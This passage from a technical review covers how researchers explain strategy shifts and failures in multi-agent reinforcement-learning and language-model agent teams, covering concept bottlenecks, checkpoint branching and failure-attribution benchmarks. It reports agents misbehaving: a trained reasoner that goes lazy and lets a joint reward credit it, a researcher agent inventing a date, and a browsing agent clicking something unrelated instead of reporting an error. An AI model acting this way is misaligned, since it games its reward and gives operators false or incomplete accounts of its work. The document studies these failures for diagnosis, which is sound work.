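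Incentive explanations can also help predict what a new rule would do. Agents in a trading competition bought far more supplies than they needed, and researchers used an estimated game to test whether higher storage costs would prevent this. Purchases fell as storage costs rose, but no reasonable cost was high enough to stop the overbuying.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of strategy combinations. If the agents are interchangeable, three agents with three strategies have only 10 combinations, but ten agents with ten strategies have 92,378. Simulating each of those 10,000 times would take over 900 million runs. Analysts can reduce the work by simulating only some combinations and estimating the others, or by treating groups of agents as one player, with some loss of accuracy.

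A more serious weakness is that the analysis covers only the strategies the analyst included. An analyst who studied hide-and-seek without box surfing would have found ramp defence to be a stable end point. Adding strategies doesn't steadily reduce the error. In one small game that Wellman and colleagues discuss, the most a player could gain by deviating from the predicted outcome rose from 3 with one strategy included to 4 with two and 5 with three, then fell to zero when the fourth and last was added. Small payoff differences, such as 36.9 versus 36.8 in the auction, may also be noise, and the simulator may not match the real system.

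Incentives may also explain only part of an outcome, as Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) shows in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*. He asked four language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. He estimated the payoffs between the three types, then simulated populations of 12 agents, four of each type, in which types with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. Each run ended when only one type was left.

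With strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, cooperative agents earned more than aggressive ones against every type of opponent, so aggressive agents took over in only 2% of 500 runs. Cooperative agents took over in 49% and neutral agents in 49%. These two types nearly always cooperated with each other, so their payoffs differed little and chance determined which one took over. When each move had a 10% chance of being accidentally flipped, aggressive agents took over in 24% of runs, so a payoff table estimated without such errors would poorly predict the behaviour of a system that has them.

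An incentive can explain a change only if payoffs can affect behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning or copying successful agents. A language-model agent with fixed weights may have no such mechanism unless it sees its payoffs and reasons about them. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares five language models with an evolutionary model as the payoffs in a game grow larger. The evolutionary model moved towards constant defection, while the language models, taken together, became more cooperative. The comparison is only descriptive, because the language-model agents were not under selection as the rules in the evolutionary model were. Still, it is a reason not to assume that agents changed their behaviour because the new behaviour earns higher payoffs. To support that claim, an operator would have to change the payoffs and check whether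 the behaviour changes in response.

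## How can the cause of a strategy shift during training be found?

Researchers can alter what one agent knows at a given point in training to see what its current strategy depends on. They can also alter the training itself and check whether the agents still learn that strategy. Altering an agent's knowledge takes much less compute, but showing why the strategy changed usually requires altering the training.

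### Policies that act on readable concepts

It is hard to alter one piece of knowledge in an ordinary neural network, because its internal numbers have no obvious meaning. Grupen gets round this with a concept bottleneck policy, which splits the agent's network into two parts. One part turns the observation o into estimates ĉ of a list of facts that people can understand, such as where a teammate is and which way it faces. The other part chooses the action a from those estimates alone:

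o → ĉ → a

Training minimises a loss, or measure of error, with two terms:

L = L_RL + λ L_C

L_RL is the standard reinforcement-learning loss, which depends on reward. L_C is the sum of the errors in the concept estimates, measured against the true values from the simulator. For a number such as a position, the error is the squared difference, and for a yes-or-no fact it is a log loss, which is largest for confident wrong answers. The weight λ sets how much L_C counts. The concept errors aren't part of the agent's reward, so the agent has no incentive to avoid situations that are hard to describe.

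To test whether a policy uses concept j, the researcher overwrites its estimate ĉ_j with a fixed value c̄_j while the agent plays, and measures the loss:

lost reward = (average total reward with ĉ_j) − (average total reward with c̄_j)

Grupen tried this on pairs of agents that cook and deliver tomato soup. One kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so the agents could divide the work or cook separately. Overwriting everything an agent estimated about its teammate ruined the performance of a pair that divided the work but did not harm a pair that cooked separately. Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself revealed lazy agents, because when one agent never moved, overwriting its estimates did not reduce the team's reward.

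Grupen then overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time with a fixed value. In the pair that divided the work, reward fell only when the teammate's orientation was overwritten. This might have happened just because the fixed value was unfamiliar to the network, so Grupen repeated the test with orientations that the agent often saw in its teammate and with ones that it didn't. Reward fell in both cases.

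### Capture the flag and Clean Up

Grupen also ran the test during training, on two teams of two playing capture the flag. At episode 45 the red team was losing, but by episode 55 it had found a dominant strategy. Overwriting the red agents' concepts at episode 55 gave these results:

| Overwritten estimate | Red agent R1 | Red agent R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own orientation | Reward falls | Reward falls |
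| Orientation of blue agent B1 | Reward falls | Reward falls |
| Orientation of the other two agents | No loss | Reward falls |
| Position of the red flag | Reward falls | Reward falls |
| Position of the blue flag | No loss | Reward falls |

R1 relied on information about itself, its own flag and one opponent, as a defender would. R2 relied on information about every player and both flags, which suggests an attacker that crosses the whole map. Recorded games confirmed that R1 defended, R2 attacked and B1 was the blue team's attacker.

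This explains well which agent was doing what at episode 55, but not why the red team changed after episode 45. The red agents may have found the division of roles through random exploration, or the blue team may have changed in a way that made dividing roles advantageous.

In the second case, a game called Clean Up, agents earn reward by harvesting fruit, which grows only if an agent cleans a polluted river. When Grupen overwrote concepts, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 moved together. The two agents also stood idle more and ended up closer to each other. It looked as if they had been coordinating.

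Grupen checked this by comparing the effects of all the interventions. The data for each intervention were the rewards that every agent earned when one concept of one agent was overwritten. Grupen then used lasso regression to predict the results of each intervention from the results of the others. Lasso regression sets most coefficients to zero, and each remaining one becomes a link in a graph.

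The graph had a strong link between two of agent 1's own estimates, the position of the nearest pollution and the orientation of agent 4, but no link between agent 1's concepts about agent 2 and agent 2's concepts about agent 1. Agent 4 kept running to the river to clean it, and fruit then appeared in the patch it had left. Agent 1 used both estimates to decide when to run to that patch. Overwriting either estimate disrupted this routine and made agent 1 collide with agent 2. The two agents' rewards had moved together because of these collisions, which the experiment caused.

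A link in such a graph means only that two interventions have similar results. In a toy game that Grupen uses to explain the method, two agents each pull one of two levers. If both choose correctly, agent 1 can earn another point by picking the right one of two doors. Overwriting agent 2's lever concept makes agent 2 guess which lever to pull, so agent 1 reaches the doors only half the time. Overwriting agent 1's door concept makes agent 1 guess the door. Either way, agent 1 loses half a point on average, so the graph links the two. Here agent 1 does depend on agent 2, but the graph could also link two unrelated problems that each lowered an agent's score by half a point. Confirming the collision in Clean Up required a recording of the game.

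### Where the concepts come from

Someone has to choose the concepts and supply their true values before training begins. The choice of concepts can affect the agents' strategy as well as the explanation of it. When Grupen removed orientation from the list and trained new cooks, the new cooks relied mainly on whether their teammate was carrying soup. So ordinary agents, which have no such list, may not coordinate by orientation.

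The weight λ also has to be chosen carefully, because high values reduce reward. Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values. Those with λ up to 0.5 earned as much as ordinary policies. Above 0.75 reward fell, and from 5 upwards it dropped to zero in all but the simplest kitchen. A policy may also hide extra information in its concept estimates, which is called leakage. If it hid a lot, replacing the estimates with the true values would lower reward sharply. In Clean Up, the replacement lowered reward only slightly, so there was probably some leakage but not much.

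These games are small, and every fact on the list can be read from the simulator. It would be much harder to list in advance everything that matters when agents work together on a software project.

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) allows for an incomplete list of concepts. Its agents, which play tag in teams of up to five, can have an extra channel for information that the concepts miss. Training discourages this channel from duplicating the concepts. But the channel's contents have no names, so nobody can overwrite them in a meaningful way. The researchers expect policies to become less interpretable as the channel gets larger, though they leave a full test of this to later work.

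Agents can also learn their own concepts without labels. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which each agent condenses its history into a small set of concepts and uses them to judge its possible actions. A separate network must reconstruct the agent's observation from these concepts, which keeps them tied to things in the game. The researchers then identify what each concept represents by measuring which parts of the reconstruction it affects most. The agents did badly on a hard StarCraft map with 8 concepts and much better with 24.

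In one StarCraft battle, Concept 9 became much more active just as the team began a coordinated counter-attack. Sun and colleagues associate this concept with a particular enemy unit. The increase in activity could plausibly explain the team's new focus, but this explanation is based on timing. To show that the counter-attack depended on Concept 9, researchers would have to overwrite the concept's activation and see whether the team still attacked.

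### Agents that are already trained

All of these methods require the researcher to build the concepts into the agents before training. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* for methods that work on existing networks. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a fact from a network's internal activity. Researchers have used probes to study what the game-playing program AlphaZero learned. They can also train probes on each saved version of an agent to find roughly when it began to represent a fact such as a teammate's position.

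However, an agent may represent a fact without using it. To test whether the agent uses it, a researcher can copy internal activity from one run into another (activation patching) and check whether the agent's actions change. Poupart and colleagues, who report no experiments of their own, warn that such methods can produce illusory explanations. There is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with.

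Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. They had 6,400 game records from two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play. They fed the text of the games to a different language model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that became more or less common during training. This approach doesn't require access to the trained agent's weights.

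The researchers found that some of the agent's habits changed with training, including posing as Napoleon and switching languages mid-conversation. To test such findings, they asked other language models which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description of the supposed change. The descriptions helped significantly for 26 of 29 groups of related features, but for only 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses drawn from written summaries of the games. In tests with people, many descriptions that seemed interesting did not help.

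Even a reliable description of this kind shows only that a behaviour became more or less common during training. Yan and colleagues also used their findings to rewrite an untrained agent's prompt, which raised its score by 14.2%. This suggests that some of the behaviours help an agent win, but it doesn't show whether the model learned them for that reason.

### A cause in the learning rule

The training method may sometimes encourage a strategy shift. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of language-model agents that take turns on maths problems. A planner proposes the next step and a reasoner carries it out. Both run on the same model with different prompts, and a training method called ReMA rewards them jointly for a correct final answer.

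After training, the reasoner often did almost nothing. In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank, so the pair answered 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260.

To measure this laziness, the researchers hid one turn by blocking the model's attention to it, and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant the hidden turn had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence, but afterwards the reasoner had far less than the planner. The researchers used a new prompt to instruct the reasoner never to give empty replies and the planner not to do the final calculation. This narrowed the gap in influence but did not close it.

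On the MATH500 test, the untrained pair answered 375 of 500 problems correctly (75.0%), the trained pair 372 (74.4%), and the trained pair with the new prompt 378 (75.6%). These differences could easily be chance. The evidence for laziness comes from the influence measurements. Over a longer training run, the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero, and after 150 steps the pair's reward collapsed too.

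Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a division in ReMA's training objective. ReMA gives each run an advantage A, which is positive if the run did better than the average attempt at the same problem and negative if it did worse. It then divides the effect of each turn by T, the number of turns in the run, to avoid favouring long runs. Leaving out other factors, each turn counts as A / T.

Suppose two runs both reach the right answer, with A = 1, but one takes 2 turns and the other 6:

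- Each turn of the short run counts as 1/2.
- Each turn of the long run counts as 1/6.

If the two runs were identical until the reasoner returned a blank in one and did some work in the other, training reinforces the blank three times as strongly as the work. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that the shorter run has the larger effect at that turn unless the longer run's effect before the division is at least T_long / T_short times as large. That ratio is 3 in this example. They also found that runs with lazy behaviour had fewer turns during the first 20 steps of training.

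The argument is weaker for runs that fail. If A = −1, each turn counts as −1/2 in the short run and −1/6 in the long one, so training discourages each turn of the short run three times as strongly. Zhang and colleagues write that the shorter failed run is penalised less, but that contradicts their formula. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the extra encouragement for short runs that succeed and the extra discouragement for those that fail should roughly cancel out, so dividing by T doesn't by itself explain a preference for short runs.

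A better test is to remove the division and train again. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced laziness but didn't eliminate it. They therefore added a reward for turns that influence the next one, and another for restarting at the right moment after a mistake. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four maths tests:

| Training method | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
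|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Division removed, restart reward added | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Division kept, both rewards added | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Division removed, both rewards added | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |

The division seems to do harm, since removing it improved every score when both rewards were used. But if laziness persists without the division, something else must also sustain it. The joint reward may be one such cause, because it credits the reasoner for a correct answer even when the planner did all the work. The table is indirect evidence, because it measures accuracy rather than laziness. Some of the tests are also small. AIME24 has 30 problems, of which the best version solved six and the others solved four each.

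### Branching from a saved checkpoint

A researcher can test a possible cause by resuming training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, taken shortly before the shift. Some runs continue unchanged, and others continue with one thing altered. Since all the runs share the same history up to the checkpoint, any systematic difference between the two groups comes from the alteration. Training again from the beginning would take more computation, and the new run may never reach the situation in which the shift occurred.

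This could settle the question the capture-the-flag study left open. A researcher could branch from episode 45 and stop the blue team from learning. If the red team still developed an attacker and a defender as often as in the unchanged branches, the shift didn't depend on further changes in the blue team. Branching from earlier checkpoints as well would show when the shift became likely.

*LLM-ALSO* (2026) uses this design to improve the training of multi-agent teams. At fixed checkpoints, a language model proposes small changes to the reward. From the same checkpoint, the system trains one branch with each proposed change and another with the existing reward. It adopts a change only if the branch trained with that change does better than the unchanged one and the gain looks stable.

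Comparing one unchanged branch with one altered branch isn't enough to find the cause of a shift. If the shift occurs in half of all branches regardless of the alteration, a quarter of these comparisons will show it in the unchanged branch but not in the altered one, and the alteration will seem to have prevented it. This risk is serious when learning is chaotic. Repeating both kinds of branch with different random seeds reduces it. If the shift occurred in nine of ten unchanged branches and two of ten altered ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction only about 3 times in 1,000.

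It is also easy to change more than one setting at a time. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a single change per run and illustrates this with a series of six attempts to stabilise the training of a coding agent. The last attempt was stable for 146 steps, although the agent wasn't learning. But the "one change" listed for it covers five settings, including a lower learning rate and a limit of ten turns, so the run can't show which of them mattered.

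Restarting from a checkpoint can itself affect training. *AutoRL* (2026) restores the model, the optimizer (which updates the weights and keeps a running record of past updates), and the available states that control randomness and the order of the data. *LLMZero* (2026) restores only the model's weights and resets the optimizer and the position in the data. This allows changes to settings such as the batch size, but the reset may then cause differences from the original run. For a fair comparison, branches with unchanged settings need the same reset. In a multi-agent system, the checkpoint must also include every other agent that is still learning.

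Researchers who reuse logged experience to save computation, instead of letting the agents play again, can misjudge what caused a shift. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that this can happen because a single experience changes the learner, which then collects different experiences. Suppose a researcher wants to know what would have happened if a seeker in hide-and-seek had learned nothing from its first success with a ramp. The later logs are full of games in which seekers use ramps, so a learner trained on them would learn to use ramps anyway. If it had to play its own games, it might not try a ramp again for a long time.

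Rege proves that the results of training on fixed logs can't in general show what effect a change to the learner would have if the learner collected new data. In one of his examples, the effect has opposite signs in the two settings. Logs are sufficient in some special cases, such as when the learner affects future data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the logs cover the actions that the altered learner would take.

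Researchers can still use logged experience to choose what to test. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) scores each record in an agent's most recent batch of experience by how closely its update matches a change towards the behaviour being studied. *RL-IF* (2026) extends this kind of analysis over several rounds of training. A researcher could then start a new training run from the checkpoint just before a high-scoring record and leave that record out.

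The main obstacle is cost. Yan and colleagues spent about $30,000 on training and analysed two runs. If those two runs account for all of it, twenty branches, each half as long as a run, would cost about $150,000. Storing every checkpoint that might be needed later adds to the cost. *LLMZero* lowers the cost by training and saving only a small set of added weights. Shorter branches are cheaper too, but they can miss slow effects. In hide-and-seek, a branch of a few million games from the start of fort building would probably have ended before the seekers began using ramps, which happened about 75 million games later.

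## How well can the agent and step behind a failed run be named from its log?

Branching from a checkpoint suits agents that are still learning. Language-model agents with fixed weights have no training to branch from, so when a team of them fails a task, the operator usually starts with the log of the failed run. Failure attribution means naming the agent and step responsible for the failure. Because a log can run to more than a hundred steps, much of the research tries to use language models to read it.

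### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a formal definition of the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ(i,t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t, with all earlier steps unchanged. Then:

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

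A run may contain several decisive errors, so the target is the earliest one:

(i\*, t\*) = the pair with the smallest t among those where Δ(i,t) = 1

This is a counterfactual about a single run, the highest of Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. The log records the actual run, τ, but not the altered run, τ(i,t), which never took place. Anyone who names the step from the log alone is therefore estimating how the altered run would have ended.

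Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 126 come from teams assembled by a program called CaptainAgent, and their logs average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, and their logs have between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent 23 to 31 hours each and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their cases. They settled disagreements by discussion, and nobody re-ran the teams to check the labels.

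### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods with the language model GPT-4o:

- **Whole log at once:** the model receives the entire log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning, one more step at a time, and says each time whether the newest step contains the decisive error. It stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

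For a log of 128 steps, the first method needs one query, binary search needs seven, and reading step by step needs up to 128.

Of the three methods, reading the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% correct. Reading step by step was best at naming the step, but was correct only 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over the short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task in the prompt. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that random guessing finds the step in 19.1% of the short logs and 4.2% of the long ones, an average of 11.7%. Even the best of the three methods was therefore barely better than chance at finding the step.

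### Following an error through the run

A log reader has to tell the step that introduced an error from later steps that repeated it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When, in which a team had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12 a browsing agent retrieved one of the rankings, which had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. The error began at step 16, when an assistant comparing the two rankings left *Demon Slayer* out of the top ten and put the eleventh film in its place. It became visible at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

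In DeFA, a language model first links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. It then flags steps that may violate the task's requirements and traces where their content came from and what happened to it afterwards. In the film example, this produces the chain 12 → 16 → 19. Finally, the model compares the suspect steps by judging whether a correct action was possible at each one and whether that action would have prevented the failure. When a log is long, DeFA gives the model one stretch in full and summaries of the rest.

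The method of Liao and colleagues works backwards from the step where the failure appears, collecting the steps that supplied information to it. It then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops, in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress. Each search contributes at most two candidates, and a model picks the one whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. Without the loop search, the method's accuracy on the short logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Both methods end with a counterfactual question, which a language model answers by reading the log, without rerunning anything.

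In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) argue that links between steps are not enough to find the error, because an agent can faithfully pass on a wrong result or misread a correct one. In one run, a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent read this as Quincy and Honolulu. For each step, BLADE selects up to two earlier steps that it probably relied on. A model then classifies how the agent used them, for example whether it introduced a new error, passed on an old one or repaired one. BLADE uses these classifications in its final judgement but can overrule them. Adding them to the links raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on four sets of runs. This gain is small, since 3.4 points on the 58 long logs of Who&When is two logs.

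### Learning from labelled failures

Other methods train a model on many labelled failures. Expert labels are scarce, so *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a way to produce labels automatically. The system corrupts one step of a successful run and keeps the altered run if it fails. It also searches failed runs for a step that, when corrected, makes the run succeed.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small neural network on runs labelled in this way. The network turns the text of each step into a list of numbers and combines it with information from the neighbouring steps. It processes earlier and later steps separately, because earlier steps help to show whether a step was wrong, while later ones show its consequences. It also summarises each agent from the steps that agent took, and adds the summary to the numbers for those steps. It then gives every agent and every step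 a probability of being at fault.

On 790 test runs from the same collection, ASCon named the right agent in 81.0% and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, these figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. When Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's predictions as hints to the prompt of the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%.

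*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains its method on the internal activity of a language model as it reads the log. Part of the input is how far the activity at each step departs from the average in successful runs. Some evidence suggests that this activity contains information missing from a model's answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the best of three prompts on a small model, Qwen 7B, found the right step in 14.3% of short logs, while a linear probe on the same model's activity found it in 47.6%. But the probe learned from labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where in a run errors usually fall.

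### The best current scores

The table compares results on Who&When from late 2026. The figures for all logs weight short and long logs by their number.

| Method and model | Right agent, all logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right step, all logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | – | – | 52.7% |
| Direct question, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47.3% |
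| BLADE, Jev | 64.1% | 54.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | 71.4% | 50.8% | 35.7% | 46.2% |
| Error-propagation modelling, GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | – | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| Whole log at once, GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | – | – | 17.9% |

The best methods now find the step in about half of the runs and the agent in about seven out of ten. The order within the table is less certain, because the studies used different models and some of the gaps are small. For example, DeFA leads BLADE by 11 logs out of 184. The strongest evidence for DeFA comes from Deng and colleagues, who compared the methods on three models, using the same model for every method each time. DeFA beat the next-best method by 7.6 to 9.8 points in all three comparisons.

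The two direct questions come from Zheng and colleagues, who put them to commercial models about 63 short and 28 long logs. Without any added method, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well as the much older GPT-4o did with error-propagation modelling. When Liao and colleagues tried error-propagation modelling with three newer open models, accuracy dropped to about 40% on the short logs and 25 to 29% on the long ones, perhaps because they had fitted its prompts too closely to GPT-4o.

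The low score in the last row is partly due to near misses. GLM-5.2 named the exact step in only 17.9% of logs, but it came within one step in 46.7% and within three in 68.5%. DeFA came within three steps in 71.7%, hardly more. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log at once came within three steps more often than DeFA did (72.8% against 69.0%). A person who reads the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain little from DeFA's more elaborate method. However, coming within three steps is easy when a log has only nine.

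Some of the near misses may be counting errors. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the long logs and added a short reminder of the instructions the human annotators had followed. With the correct answer also in the prompt, GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 6% to 24%.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Scores are much higher on failures that researchers have planted. The largest collection, *Who&When Pro* (2026), has 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to some point and then inserted an error, so the faulty step is known. On these runs, Jin and colleagues report 91.4% step accuracy for ReCast after training it on other runs from the collection. DeFA reached 80.3% on a sample of 300, compared with 69.7% when the same model read the whole log at once.

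The most direct comparison comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested BLADE on planted and natural errors in runs by the same agent team, Magentic-One. BLADE found 80.9% of the planted errors but only 31.0% of the natural ones.

One likely reason is that a planted error interrupts a run that was going well, while a natural failure often contains several mistakes, most of them not decisive. Of the steps BLADE flagged as introducing an error, 59.5% were the decisive step in the planted Magentic-One failures, compared with 11.9% in Who&When.

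Planted errors can also leave traces that give them away. Magentic-One keeps a record of the orchestrator's instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, Guo and colleagues found that the planted step was the only one that didn't match this record, so a program could have found it without understanding the task. They removed the record before their tests, so the mismatch can't explain BLADE's high score. But an operator who reads that a tool finds 90% of errors should check whether those errors were planted.

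### Two definitions of the faulty step

Researchers also disagree about which step a method should name. Suppose a team must work out how old a bridge was when it closed. It opened in 1913 and closed in 1998, so the correct answer is 85.

| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step have saved the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator assigns the work | No mistake to correct | Yes |
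| 2 | The researcher finds the closing year, 1998 | No mistake to correct | Yes |
| 3 | The researcher can't find the opening year and invents 1931 | Yes | Yes, if the verifier notices |
| 4 | The calculator works out 1998 − 1931 = 67 | No mistake to correct | Yes, if the verifier notices |
| 5 | The verifier, who should check every figure against a source, approves 67 | Yes | No |
| 6 | The orchestrator passes on the answer, 67 | No mistake to correct | No |

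Under the 2025 definition, the mistakes at steps 3 and 5 are both decisive, and the target is step 3 because it came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t\* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure

The verifier could still have caught the invented year after step 3, but no agent was left to catch it after step 5. The target is therefore step 5, and the responsible agent is the verifier.

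Both definitions describe the run correctly, but they answer different questions. Step 3 explains why the team had a wrong year, and step 5 explains why it didn't catch the error. An operator could address the first problem by requiring the researcher to cite a source for every figure, and the second by giving the verifier a way to look figures up. If the verifier approves nearly everything, fixing it would probably prevent more failures, including ones that start with other agents.

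Each definition also requires judgment from the annotator. The definition based on inevitable failure doesn't strictly fit step 5, because the orchestrator might still have rechecked the year at step 6. Step 5 is the target only because checking was the verifier's job and not the orchestrator's, so this definition works best when the roles are clear. The 2025 definition depends on what the correct action would have been. Correcting step 3 saves the run if the researcher should have found the real year, but the team might still have failed if the researcher should have admitted that it couldn't find it.

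Chen and colleagues applied their definition to their own dataset, TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs. The best log-reading method found the faulty step in 30.3% of them, even when given the correct answer and the agents' full inputs, which help considerably. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 8% when the faulty step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes, such as dividing up the task badly, may not show until later steps go wrong.

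### When the labels are in doubt

Even with a single definition, experts can disagree. The annotators of Who&When initially disagreed on about 20% of cases. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the dataset's cases, all from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, and judged the label uncertain in 14. They found three reasons, and some cases had more than one:

- In nine cases, the team had made several separate attempts. One team looked for a web page by scrolling, then through a calendar, and then made two more attempts. Different attempts failed for different reasons.
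- In five cases, the fault lay in the coordination between agents. During the calendar attempt, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. Instead of reporting this, the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated.
- In seven cases, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

Repeated attempts also widen the gap between the two definitions. If correcting the mistake in any attempt would have saved the run, the 2025 definition picks the first attempt, even though failure became inevitable only in the last one.

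Step accuracy depended heavily on whether the label was certain:

| Model | 15 certain cases | 14 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o where the labels were clear but worse where they were unclear. So its 7% score may reflect disagreement with doubtful labels rather than poor diagnosis, though the groups are too small to be confident of this. The contrast may also be somewhat exaggerated, because Ma and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing the models' answers with the labels and may have been quicker to doubt labels that the models had contradicted.

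Because some labels are doubtful, a method could diagnose failures well and still score far below 100%. Doubtful labels don't explain all the errors, though, since GPT-5 missed nearly half of the cases whose labels were certain. Ma and colleagues conclude that a suspected step should be tested by changing it and running the team again.

### Naming the kind of failure

Another approach is to name the kind of failure instead of the step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which distinguishes 14 kinds of failure based on more than 1,600 runs. The survey concludes from MAST that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

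The click on the missing control fits one of MAST's categories, inter-agent misalignment. An operator can assign the failure to this category without having to choose between blaming the orchestrator and blaming the browsing agent. Counting failures by category is also useful. If most of a team's failures involve misalignment, the operator has a reason to look at how the agents give and follow instructions before paying for a better model.

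But a category identifies only the type of failure. An operator can't tell from the label "misalignment" why the orchestrator believed the control existed, which agent to change, or whether the team would have found the answer if the two agents had understood each other. Language models also struggle to assign categories correctly. Using a different taxonomy, DeFA with GLM-5.2 identified the right category in only 41.0% of the planted failures, although it found the right step in 80.3%.

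An operator who counts categories only in failed runs can mistake a common habit for a cause, even when the categories are correct. For example, if a team skips verification in 60% of its failed runs and 60% of its successful ones, skipping verification doesn't explain why some runs fail and others succeed.

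## What do logs leave out, and do agents' stated reasons fill the gap?

A method that reads a log can use only what the log contains. For example, one team got a bridge's age wrong because its researcher gave the opening year as 1931 instead of 1913. If the log stores only what each agent wrote, an operator can't tell whether the researcher invented the year, misread it, or copied it from a page that was wrong, and each of these errors needs a different fix.

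### Traces and spans

Many logging tools store a run as a trace made up of spans. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a web search. It has a name, a start and end time, and a set of labelled details called attributes. Each span except the first also identifies its parent, the operation that started it, so the spans form a tree. Part of the bridge team's trace might look like this:

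| Span | Started by | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Run the orchestrator | – | 0–41 |
| Run the researcher | Orchestrator | 2–19 |
| First model call | Researcher | 2–6 |
| Web search | Researcher | 6–8 |
| Second model call | Researcher | 8–19 |

The operator can see that the researcher searched once and then called the model again, but not what the search returned. A trace in this sense may therefore omit much of what a full trace would record.

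OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, so that tools from different companies can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies what the span for running an agent should contain:

| Requirement | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Always | Type of operation, model provider |
| When available or applicable | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model requested; type of error |
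| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature (how much randomness the model uses), numbers of tokens, reason the model stopped |
| Only if the operator opts in | Input messages, output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |

The last row contains everything the agent read or wrote. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Even when an operator opts in to recording messages, logging tools may shorten or filter them.

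The other rows can still help explain a change. For example, the span can record both the model the operator requested (gpt-4) and the exact version that answered (gpt-4-0613). If a provider starts serving a new version under the old name, the recorded version changes.

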